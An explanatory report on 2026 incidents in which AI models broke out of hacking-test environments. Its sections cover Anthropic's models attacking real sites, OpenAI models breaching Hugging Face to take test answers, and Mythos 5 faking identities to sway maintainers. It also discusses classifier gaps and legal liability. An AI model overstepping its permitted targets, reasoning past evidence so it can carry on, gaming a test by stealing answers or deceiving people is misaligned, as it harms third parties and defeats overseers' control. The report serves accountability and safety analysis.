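None of Anthropic's prompts stated which systems the model was allowed to attack. To test the effect of this omission, Anthropic restarted Opus 4.7 from points in its transcript and changed what the model saw. With no changes, the model acted against the real website in about 69% of the reruns. When the site displayed a notice that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. When a note from the operator prohibited access, the rate fell to zero.

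A similar experiment with Mythos 5 makes it doubtful that a sentence in the prompt would have prevented the attack. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The incident transcripts contained as many as 2,000 actions, so an instruction at the beginning might have had little influence by the end.

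In two incidents, the model looked elsewhere because its intended target had become unavailable. In the third incident, the target shut down after its set 24 hours, while the research model was still working. In the fourth, the early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible and tried to abort. The abort command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its evaluation harness, the software that runs a model through a test. The model tried to give up seven more times before the session ended. Anthropic was responsible for the failed command, however much blame Irregular deserves for the open connection.

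A working way to quit might have prevented the third incident as well. Anthropic replayed the incident with an added instruction that the model could quit without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model quit within four turns after the target disappeared.

### Anthropic's change of mind about its models

In July, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a failure to give the model the right values and goals. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation and seemed to believe it. By September, Anthropic thought it had been too quick to take the models' statements at face value. It now faulted the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on.

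The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the outputs the model had received during the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions. In another experiment, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to uploading the package. The model became far more likely to write that its target might be real, but it was no less likely to proceed. It abandoned the original upload only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those reruns it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

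Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks its task. The version without these exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose that one. It now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's conduct, although it could not identify a single root cause.

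An outside evaluator could not have known about that choice or corrected it. However, Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Both statements can be true, because isolation keeps even a reckless model from reaching real targets, and a better-behaved model may do no harm even if isolation fails.

Irregular wrote that the incident reveals nothing particularly notable about the capabilities or behaviour of any specific model, because most of the leading ones could have broken into such a weak site. This is a fair point about capabilities, but Anthropic found clear differences in behaviour when it ran eight models through a simulated hacking test whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet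 5. The exact rates may not carry over to real tests, since the software running the simulation was set up to provoke bad behaviour.

### Where the accounts conflict

The companies don't agree on why the internet was available. OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration in tests that were supposed to be isolated. Anthropic also cited a misconfiguration, but added that there was a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Irregular wrote that the internet access was unintentional, but argued that controlled access is sometimes essential for a realistic test. An anonymous source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular didn't fully agree on procedures and safeguards, and had different expectations of how these "typically internet-enabled" evaluations would run.

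If Irregular had promised a sealed network and accidentally left it open, Irregular would be mostly at fault. If its tests normally had some internet access and Anthropic assumed otherwise, Anthropic gave its model false information that it might have corrected by checking with Irregular. The contracts would help settle this, but the companies have not made the relevant terms public, as ComplexDiscovery notes.

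Anthropic promised to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. It attributed this approach to a blameless postmortem culture, in which engineers study a failure without looking for someone to punish. The promise describes how Anthropic meant to go about repairs, so it does not settle who was responsible either, and it does not clear Irregular of fault.

The companies also disagree about how far the problem extended. Irregular wrote that it originated in a single evaluation scenario. Anthropic wrote that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario and that the fourth came from another challenge in the same environment. Irregular's description fits the incident involving the matching name, but the PyPI upload had nothing to do with that name. More plausibly, one flaw in the network left several scenarios exposed. If so, disabling the scenario with the matching name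 would not have been enough. Irregular eventually cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to Semafor's source.

Irregular said incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic first counted six in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The figures are compatible, but neither is the rate for the exposed scenarios, which must have been higher than the average over all tests. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is also not especially low for a company that works for several developers and runs thousands of simulations before each release.

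### What Anthropic now asks of outside testers

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. It resumed them with a set of practices for any organisation that runs such tests on its own systems with Claude's cyber safeguards reduced. Anthropic published the practices on 31 August and says it follows them internally too:

- Isolation: by default, the test environment should have no internet access. Its only outside connection should be to the model itself, and the tester should confirm this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester will work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that strays.
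- Trial runs: the tester should have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The tester should also confirm that the challenge can be solved, because a model with an impossible task tends to look elsewhere.
- Explicit limits: every prompt should state which targets and actions are allowed. It should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.
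- Live monitoring: a monitor that knows the limits of the exercise should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model breaks the limits, the monitor should end the run and alert a person.

Most items on the list correspond to something that went wrong. The list omits checking invented company names, but Irregular plans to recheck its names before each run, since someone can register a matching website after the test is written.

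In banking law terms, the practices move Anthropic's arrangement closer to outsourcing. Previously, Irregular designed its scenarios and chose its own safeguards, much as a bank uses its own procedures for a customer check that another bank relies on. Now the outside tester has to follow some of the developer's procedures. Anthropic has also promised more rigorous checks on its vendors, which resembles the EU requirement that a firm inspect its contractor's work. Unlike a bank, Anthropic wrote these rules itself, and the published version does not cover who pays if a tester breaks them.

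Another difficulty is that several developers share the same tester. Anthropic's practices apply to tests of its own models, so a tester could run the same scenario under looser conditions for another client. OpenAI announced a review of its outside testing and planned to bring developers and evaluators together to discuss standards. Irregular is preparing a white paper on how to run such tests safely. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, told Semafor that even a company that follows every best practice may find it needs new ones.

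### Two incidents without Irregular

ITPro reported in August that all the incidents revealed so far had involved Irregular's environment, but Irregular had no part in two of that summer's other major cases.

The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test that OpenAI ran itself, so OpenAI can't blame an outside tester for it. According to ComplexDiscovery, the test environment had no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw in software there, used it to reach a machine that was online, and broke into Hugging Face to take the test answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and began to contain it before OpenAI's announcement. The case also shows that a capable model may escape a network that has no open connection, so a tester's duty goes beyond confirming that the internet is off.

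In the other case, the UK's AI Security Institute had given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the models were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned events, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest Anthropic models. In the most serious, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence open-source software maintainers. The attempts failed, and the institute found no resulting harm.

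The institute detected unusual data transfers through its monitoring on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Irregular's environment had been open for months without anyone noticing. The institute may have caught the problem much sooner because it knew about the connection and was watching for trouble. It was also a public body and had knowingly accepted a risk, while Irregular and its clients did not know about theirs.

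### METR's investigation

Nearly everything known about the Irregular incidents comes from the companies involved. Anthropic has hired METR to investigate its four incidents independently. Under the agreement announced in September, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the parties can extend it.

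Eight weeks from the announcement would have been early November, but METR does not appear to have published its findings. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems that employees have for safety reviews, as Abdullahi reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026).

METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of models hacking third parties. METR is an evaluator itself, so it has some stake in how people judge evaluators.

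An outside report could considerably change how the incident is understood. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research examined how OpenAI's models had behaved and published their findings by late August. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found them far more alarming than OpenAI's own technical report, which he thought lacked reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. In the Irregular case, METR could help establish what Anthropic asked for and what it checked. But METR's agreement is with Anthropic, which has not said whether Irregular will open its records to METR.

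## How a safety classifier fails, and whose failure it is

Outside testers in 2026 often worked with the models' cyber classifiers weakened or switched off. The public uses the same models with the classifiers running, but a dangerous request can still get through. The classifier itself may be at fault, the developer may have set it to block too little or never sent it the request, or the written rules behind it may not have covered that kind of harm. If the developer bought the classifier from a vendor, each company controls some of these causes.

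### From a score to a block

A classifier might score the danger of a request or an answer from 0 to 1. The developer picks a threshold, such as 0.5, and the system blocks whatever scores higher. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.8, the system blocks fewer harmless requests but also misses more dangerous ones.

Some classifiers give a separate score for each kind of harm. Iris Content Guard, described in a 2026 paper of the same name, uses the highest of its 14 category scores as the overall score. Developers may also run several classifiers at once. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models prompted or trained to detect specific kinds of violation, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude*.

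A developer can save computing power by running classifiers in stages. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) starts with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, and sends the exchanges it flags to a more thorough second stage. The probe has to be sensitive, because the second stage can't catch a harmful exchange that the probe doesn't flag.

A blocked request isn't always refused. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which knows less about dangerous biology.

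Developers often choose a threshold by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for two classifiers, one for requests to Claude and one for its answers. They kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) without exceeding set limits on false alarms. One limit allowed the false-alarm rate to rise by no more than half a percentage point on a collection of real multi-turn conversations. The finished system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random conversations from Claude's users.

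### How one setting adds fifteen misses

In an invented example, a developer called Hazel buys a classifier from a vendor called Ivy. Hazel's model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. At Ivy's default threshold, the classifier catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Hazel's customers complain, so Hazel raises the threshold, which reduces wrongful blocks to 0.1% but also lowers the catch rate to 80%.

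| | Ivy's default threshold | Hazel's higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests blocked | 95 | 80 |
| Dangerous requests missed | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,999 | about 1,000 |

Hazel had a good reason to change the setting. At the default, the classifier blocked only 1% of harmless requests, yet fewer than 1 in 100 blocked requests were dangerous. When dangerous requests are very rare, even a small error rate on harmless ones produces far more false alarms than real catches, which is called the base-rate problem. At the higher threshold, about 1 in 13 blocked requests was dangerous, and about 9,000 more people got an answer to a harmless question.

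Still, fifteen of the twenty misses result from Hazel's setting, because the classifier would have blocked those requests at the default. Hazel could reply that with a better classifier, it would not have had to choose between annoying customers and missing dangerous requests. That reply is stronger if Ivy published its catch rate only for the default, since Hazel would then have had no figure for the setting it chose. But Hazel could have tested the new threshold before using it.

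The classifier would have missed the other five requests at either threshold, but this doesn't show that Ivy did anything wrong. If Ivy advertised a catch rate of 95%, five misses in a hundred is what Hazel paid for. Even eight misses would prove little, because a classifier that catches 95% will miss eight or more out of a hundred about 13% of the time by chance.

To find out why the system missed a request, an investigator needs the score the classifier gave it. Suppose Hazel raised the threshold from the default of 0.5 to 0.8. If the request scored 0.6, it got through because of Hazel's change. If it scored 0.2, the classifier misjudged it badly and the change made no difference. Hazel should therefore log the score, the threshold and the classifier version for each request.

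*Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for safety classifiers, could not compare products by their scores because many hosted classifiers, including Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrail, did not reveal those scores. Azure's service instead assigns a severity level to harmful content, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). A customer can use the levels to decide what to block, but can't tell from them whether a missed request was a close call.

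### Four causes of a miss

The most obvious cause is the classifier's own error. The request reaches the classifier and the rules cover it, but the classifier scores it too low. *Safety-Flag* (2026), another benchmark, gives the example of a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The statement contains no slur, and one of the tested models let it through while two others flagged it.

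Sometimes a model can recognise harmful content but doesn't apply the rules it has been given. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that models given specific criteria made some errors because they didn't follow those criteria. For example, some models blocked requests just for mentioning a harmful procedure. A developer that writes clear rules may therefore still get a classifier that applies different ones.

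The threshold is another cause, as in Hazel's case.

A third possibility is that the request never went through the classifier. Developers sometimes exempt users on purpose. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that it gave some users access to models without the classifiers' restrictions, after checking that their organisations were legitimate and handled information securely. A developer may also leave traffic unscreened by accident, in which case nobody has vetted the users sending it.

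Finally, the harm policy, meaning the written rules on what the classifier should catch, may not cover the case. Anthropic calls the rules for its biology classifier a constitution. When Fable 5 came out, the classifier blocked almost everything to do with biology, including a safety margin of questions that were very likely harmless. Anthropic then rewrote the constitution to allow more of them, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. If the new rules had accidentally allowed something dangerous, a classifier that followed them perfectly would have let it through.

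*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) provides evidence of such gaps in a related kind of filter, which removes unwanted text from a model's training data. The audit ran three safety classifiers on sentences that none of four filters had flagged. One classifier, Qwen3Guard, labelled many of the sentences unsafe, mostly for non-violent crime, politically sensitive topics, sexual content or unethical acts. Of these four categories, the filters were meant to catch only sexual content. Making them more accurate at their existing task would not have helped much with the other three.

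### Who controls each cause

| Cause of the miss | Built in-house | Hosted by a vendor | Downloaded as an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own error | Developer | Vendor | Publisher of the model, though the developer can retrain it |
| Threshold | Developer | Developer, if the service offers a choice; otherwise vendor | Developer |
| Traffic not sent through the classifier | Developer | Developer, except when the service is down | Developer |
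| Harm policy | Developer | Mostly vendor | Publisher at first, then the developer if it changes the rules |

A developer with an in-house classifier controls the whole system, so the reason a harmful request got through matters mainly for deciding what to fix. For example, retraining the classifier won't help if the request never reached it.

With a hosted service, responsibility is harder to divide. *ExpGuard* describes OpenAI's Moderation API, which sorts text into categories OpenAI defined, such as hate and violence. OpenAI is responsible for what the categories cover, but the customer decides whether they suit its product. A developer that relied on a hate-speech service to block questions about nerve gas would have little reason to blame the vendor.

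The vendor can also replace the model behind a hosted service. A developer might test the service in March and find in June that it misses more harmful requests, although the developer has changed nothing. A downloaded model stays the same until the developer replaces it, so nobody else will fix its errors. If the publisher releases an improved version and the developer keeps using the old one, the developer becomes increasingly responsible for errors the new version would have avoided.

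In an outage, the vendor is responsible for its servers, but the developer has decided whether to hold requests until the service returns or let them through unchecked.

### Anthropic's eleven-month gap

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed a serious failure: its biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any of the traffic from the platforms where paid contractors talked to its models and rated the answers for use in training. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

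The cause was a flag, a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the system kept no list of requests that the classifiers would have caught. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

The classifiers never received this traffic, so the failure was not a flaw in them, and even a perfect classifier would have blocked none of these requests. An outside evaluator could have attacked the classifiers for months without discovering the problem. To find it, somebody had to compare the places where people could use the models with the places where the classifiers were running. In its previous risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

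Anthropic had built the classifiers and set the flag, so it was responsible for the gap. But it also relied on outside vendors to vet the contractors, and that vetting mattered much more with the classifiers off. Anthropic acknowledged that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated kind of attacker it worries about. It is unclear whether the vendors broke any promise, since that depends on what Anthropic had asked them to look for.

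After discovering the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to look for harmful biology in everything the contractors had written. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 on the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people test a model by deliberately asking for dangerous things. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger, partly because most of the conversations were short.

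This is fairly reassuring, but Anthropic conceded in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. The attacker's requests would then have looked like part of the job, and staff read only about 8% of the flagged red-teaming transcripts. Sonnet 5 was also acting as a classifier in this search, so it may have missed some conversations.

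Anthropic has no known victims to compensate, so its remaining tasks were to disclose the gap, repair it and correct what it had told the public. It now rates the February risk from its models' help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as low, rather than very low as it originally said. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thought this was the right thing to worry about. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had bypassed them instead. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, argues that an eleven-month gap in a critical control that also disabled its own logging is serious whatever the outcome.

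The report also disclosed a smaller incident in the same part of the business. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biology classifiers to block its answers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off the access within 90 minutes. The contractors clearly broke the rules, but the model they reached also lacked a safeguard.

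Anthropic wrote in August that it was building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections than it intends. That mistake is similar to the forgotten flag, because in both cases a setting meant for special cases ends up applying to ordinary work.

### What a buyer can know

Hazel could weigh false alarms against misses because it knew both rates, but real buyers may know neither. *SITO* (2026) tested Tuteliq, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and for the exploitation of young people. The vendor had published a model card, a document that describes a model and its performance, but for a different version from the one customers were using. Most of the test data came from people working under the same direction as those who made the training data. The vendor acknowledged in the card that none of the figures came from an outside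 evaluation and that it had not measured how often the service flags harmless text.

The vendor was candid about these limits, so a customer could not easily complain later that the card was misleading. But the card gives a customer little basis for choosing a threshold. An EU bank whose contractor supplied a document like this would struggle to satisfy its supervisor.

*SITO* was also, as far as its authors know, the first test of such a service in Ukrainian and in Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. A customer may use a classifier in a country where few people write English, even though the vendor tested it only in English. If the documentation clearly states this limit, the customer has taken the risk knowingly, but if the vendor advertised the service for every language, the vendor is much more responsible for the misses.

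Contract terms can leave a developer with most of the cost even when the vendor is plainly at fault. Suppose a developer, Hazel, pays a classifier vendor, Ivy, $60,000 a year under a contract that caps Ivy's liability at one year's fees. Ivy releases a faulty update, the classifier misses a request it should have caught, and Hazel has to pay a victim $2 million. If a court enforces the cap, Hazel can recover only $60,000 from Ivy, or 3% of its loss.

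A developer that downloads a free open model takes on almost all the risk and may have nobody to recover damages from. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many open models use, provides no warranties. It also excludes most liability for damages, unless the law requires otherwise or the parties have agreed something else in writing.

### How often classifiers miss

Published measurements show that good classifiers still miss a substantial share of harmful content. *Iris Content Guard* compares models at thresholds where each flags no more than 5% of safe items. Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses, while the next best models caught about 66% of each. Iris's makers ran this comparison, so an independent test might be less favorable. The 5% limit is also generous. It would allow about 50,000 wrongful blocks on Hazel's traffic, and a stricter limit would mean more misses.

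The same comparison shows why a single score can mislead a buyer. Many benchmarks report an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On requests, a DeepSeek model had an F1 score of 88.5%, almost the same as Iris's 88.8%. But at the 5% limit, the DeepSeek model caught only 46.6% of harmful requests. A developer choosing by F1 score could have picked the DeepSeek model and missed more than twice as many harmful requests as with Iris.

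*Safety-Flag* found that all four specialised classifiers in its test raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, which wrongly flagged about 33% of harmless items on average. However, the specialised classifiers could miss more when the harm was outside the coverage their makers had documented. A developer that uses one beyond that coverage has made a policy choice, even if the result looks like a classifier error.

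Live traffic doesn't come with correct labels as benchmarks do, so *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) used people to label posts from the social network Bluesky. They judged 2.7% of random posts unsafe, which suggests that Bluesky's moderation, a combination of people and software, was leaving some harmful posts up. They judged 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had moderated to be unsafe. Two people labelled each post and a third settled disagreements, so the count of missed posts depended partly on judgement.

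This method works when harmful content is fairly common. A sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts would contain about 27 unsafe ones. But only 5 of the roughly 990,000 requests that got through at Ivy's default threshold were dangerous. If Hazel's staff read 10,000 of those requests at random, they would have only about a 5% chance of finding a dangerous one.

Developers therefore tend to check one automated system against another. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation for misuse right after responding. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, including 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both systems missed. However,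 since June the method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

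## What regulators and injured parties can do under current law

When an AI model breaks into a company's systems during a test, US law lets the company sue the developer, the evaluator or both for negligence. However, the plaintiffs in the lawsuits that followed the summer 2026 incidents are a state and several advocacy groups, and none is suing an evaluator. New state laws let regulators penalise AI developers but put no duties on outside evaluators. In the European Union, people hurt by defective, newly marketed software will soon be able to claim compensation without proving negligence.

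### Suing for negligence in the United States

A hacked company would have to prove a duty, a breach, an injury and a causal link. When the test itself causes the harm, the duty is probably the easiest to prove, because the developer that supplies a model for hacking practice and the evaluator that runs it can both foresee that a mistake might hurt strangers. An evaluator that only writes a faulty report is harder to sue, since its mistake is further removed from the harm.

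The plaintiff must also show what a careful company would have done. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks US courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. Plaintiffs would then have to prove that a company was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, where norms are still emerging.

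The organisations hacked from Irregular's test environment can make the fairly simple argument that anyone running a hacking test should first make sure the network is sealed. Hugging Face would need a different argument, since OpenAI's environment had no direct internet connection. It could point to the warnings OpenAI had before the attack. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a complaint in which a legal nonprofit alleges that OpenAI's agents had reached the internet by 26 May and took control of an internal software tool on 26 June. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. The agents attacked Hugging Face that same week. If those dates are right, a jury might well find the restart careless.

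Anthropic has since published practices for outside testers that might have prevented its own incidents. California's Evidence Code stops a plaintiff from using later precautions like these to prove that a company was careless beforehand, so that companies aren't afraid to fix problems. But a victim of a future incident could cite the practices as evidence of what a careful tester does. In *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly expects the next company in this position to have trouble arguing that it could not have foreseen the harm.

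Even a plaintiff with good evidence of carelessness may struggle to show an injury that courts will compensate. A hacked company's losses are mostly staff time and the cost of an investigation, and courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss in negligence. A clinic with spoiled vaccines would have a stronger claim than a company whose database a model had only copied.

Causation is hard to prove when several developers' models have attacked the same website, as seems to have happened in Irregular's tests. A California rule might help the website's owner. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not show whose pellet had hit his eye. The state's supreme court made each hunter prove that he had not caused the injury. The owner could ask a court to treat the developers the same way, but would first have to show that each had been careless.

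The owner would also need records that it doesn't have. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, notes that the party that caused an incident may hold the main evidence and may not look at it until something prompts a search. Once a lawsuit begins, the plaintiff can demand relevant documents from the defendant, but most victims would not have known whom to sue if Anthropic had not contacted them. But a plaintiff doesn't always need to understand how the model works internally. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone.

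Suing the evaluator also has practical drawbacks. Irregular is based in Tel Aviv, so an American victim would have to show that a US court has jurisdiction over it. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a foreign government, and US courts can't hear claims against foreign governments unless an exception to state immunity applies. Many victims would find a rich developer in San Francisco a more attractive defendant.

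### What California's AB 316 removes

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing, as a defence, that the system autonomously caused the harm. The rule was enacted through AB 316 and is now in the State of California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*.

The word "used" covers an evaluator that runs a developer's model, so the evaluator loses this defence too. A classifier vendor has developed an AI system, but the plaintiff would have to allege that the classifier, rather than the model it was screening, caused the harm.

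AB 316 doesn't create a new right to sue or make anyone strictly liable. The plaintiff still has to prove every part of a negligence claim. The defendant may still present evidence that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. For example, Anthropic could present evidence that Irregular was at fault for a break-in, although it could not blame Claude.

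Suppose a victim spends $100,000 on repairs, and a jury finds Irregular 70% at fault and Anthropic 30%. In California, each defendant is liable for the full amount of a financial loss like this, so the victim could collect $100,000 from Anthropic, which could then seek $70,000 from Irregular. For pain and suffering, each defendant pays only its own share. Blaming the evaluator would therefore help the developer recover money later but would not reduce what it owed the victim for repairs.

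Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. AB 316 settles only a small part of that question, and only in California.

### Why hacking laws are hard to use

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, looks like a better fit. It covers unauthorised access to almost any internet-connected computer and allows some victims to sue. It also counts the cost of investigating a break-in and restoring data as a loss, whereas courts are reluctant to compensate financial harm in negligence cases. A victim who relies on such costs must usually show at least $5,000 of them within a year.

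The obstacle is intent, because the CFAA applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and nobody at Anthropic or Irregular meant to enter a stranger's system. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) wrote in *AI Gone Rogue* that no US court had decided how to assess intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. They think a plaintiff might use a provision on recklessness, arguing that a company took a known risk when it disabled a powerful model's safeguards and ran it on a system with some route to the internet.

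However, that provision applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer, even though recklessness about the resulting damage is enough. The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite don't fully solve this problem for an evaluator that believes its network is sealed, because such an evaluator has not deliberately sent anything to anyone. In *United States v. Morris*, a court upheld the conviction of a man whose program spread further than he expected, but he had released it to get into other people's computers. In a case against Porsche, the company had deliberately sent the software update that caused the damage.

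A plaintiff who can't prove direct intent might argue wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding facts that would reveal the wrongdoing. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) uses three scenarios to show how intent might work:

- A user tells an agent to break into a system. The user is responsible, much as if the agent were an ordinary hacking tool.
- A user gives a capable agent a vague goal, and the agent breaks in to achieve it. The case may depend on how predictable the break-in was and whether the user avoided finding out.
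- An agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator could reasonably have expected. Criminal intent is much harder to establish, unless they ignored earlier incidents or disabled safety controls.

The testing incidents fall between the second and third scenarios. The developers had told the models to hack, but only inside the test. Anthropic apparently did not know that Irregular's environment was open. OpenAI seems more exposed because of the warnings in May and June, although missing a warning through carelessness is different from choosing not to look.

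Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser was shopping in customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The court found Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims and granted a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. According to Alston & Bird, the court focused on Perplexity's continued access after Amazon had told it to stop. Most victims of the testing incidents had no chance to object because they didn't know about the intrusion.

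The CFAA also bars civil claims brought under it for negligent software design, so a plaintiff who argued only that OpenAI had built its model badly would risk dismissal.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order can lead to more prosecutions but doesn't change what prosecutors must prove. UK law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya points out that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorised access, so it may not cover a company that carelessly releases a dangerous system.

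A platform may have an easier claim for breach of contract. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that breach of a website's terms may be the most immediate legal issue in the AI Security Institute's incident, in which a model created fake GitHub accounts. GitHub confirmed a violation of its terms, but the claim would belong to GitHub, not to the software maintainers the model tried to deceive.

### The lawsuits since the summer

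On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a California court over the Hugging Face break-in. LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed computers without permission, in violation of California's hacking law. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI employees or officers of causing the access with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness". LASST also cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming its AI agents.

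California's hacking law lets the owner of a computer sue, but LASST does not own the computers at Hugging Face, so it relied on California's Unfair Competition Law. That law covers unlawful business practices but requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief officials and the public on the incident. That could qualify, because in a 2023 case between a medical association and the insurer Aetna, the Supreme Court of California accepted that an organisation can lose something of value by diverting staff to counter a threat to its mission.

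LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access, not damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not taking action. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI called the suit completely without merit.

Whitmer is also one of the lawyers in a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with Public Citizen and two other groups, cites the Hugging Face incident and many others, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. It too seeks an injunction.

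The most powerful plaintiff is the state of California, which sued two OpenAI entities on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office argues that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests but had publicly disclosed only 27.

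California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and for public nuisance, an old doctrine about interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither theory requires the state to show that it was hacked. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

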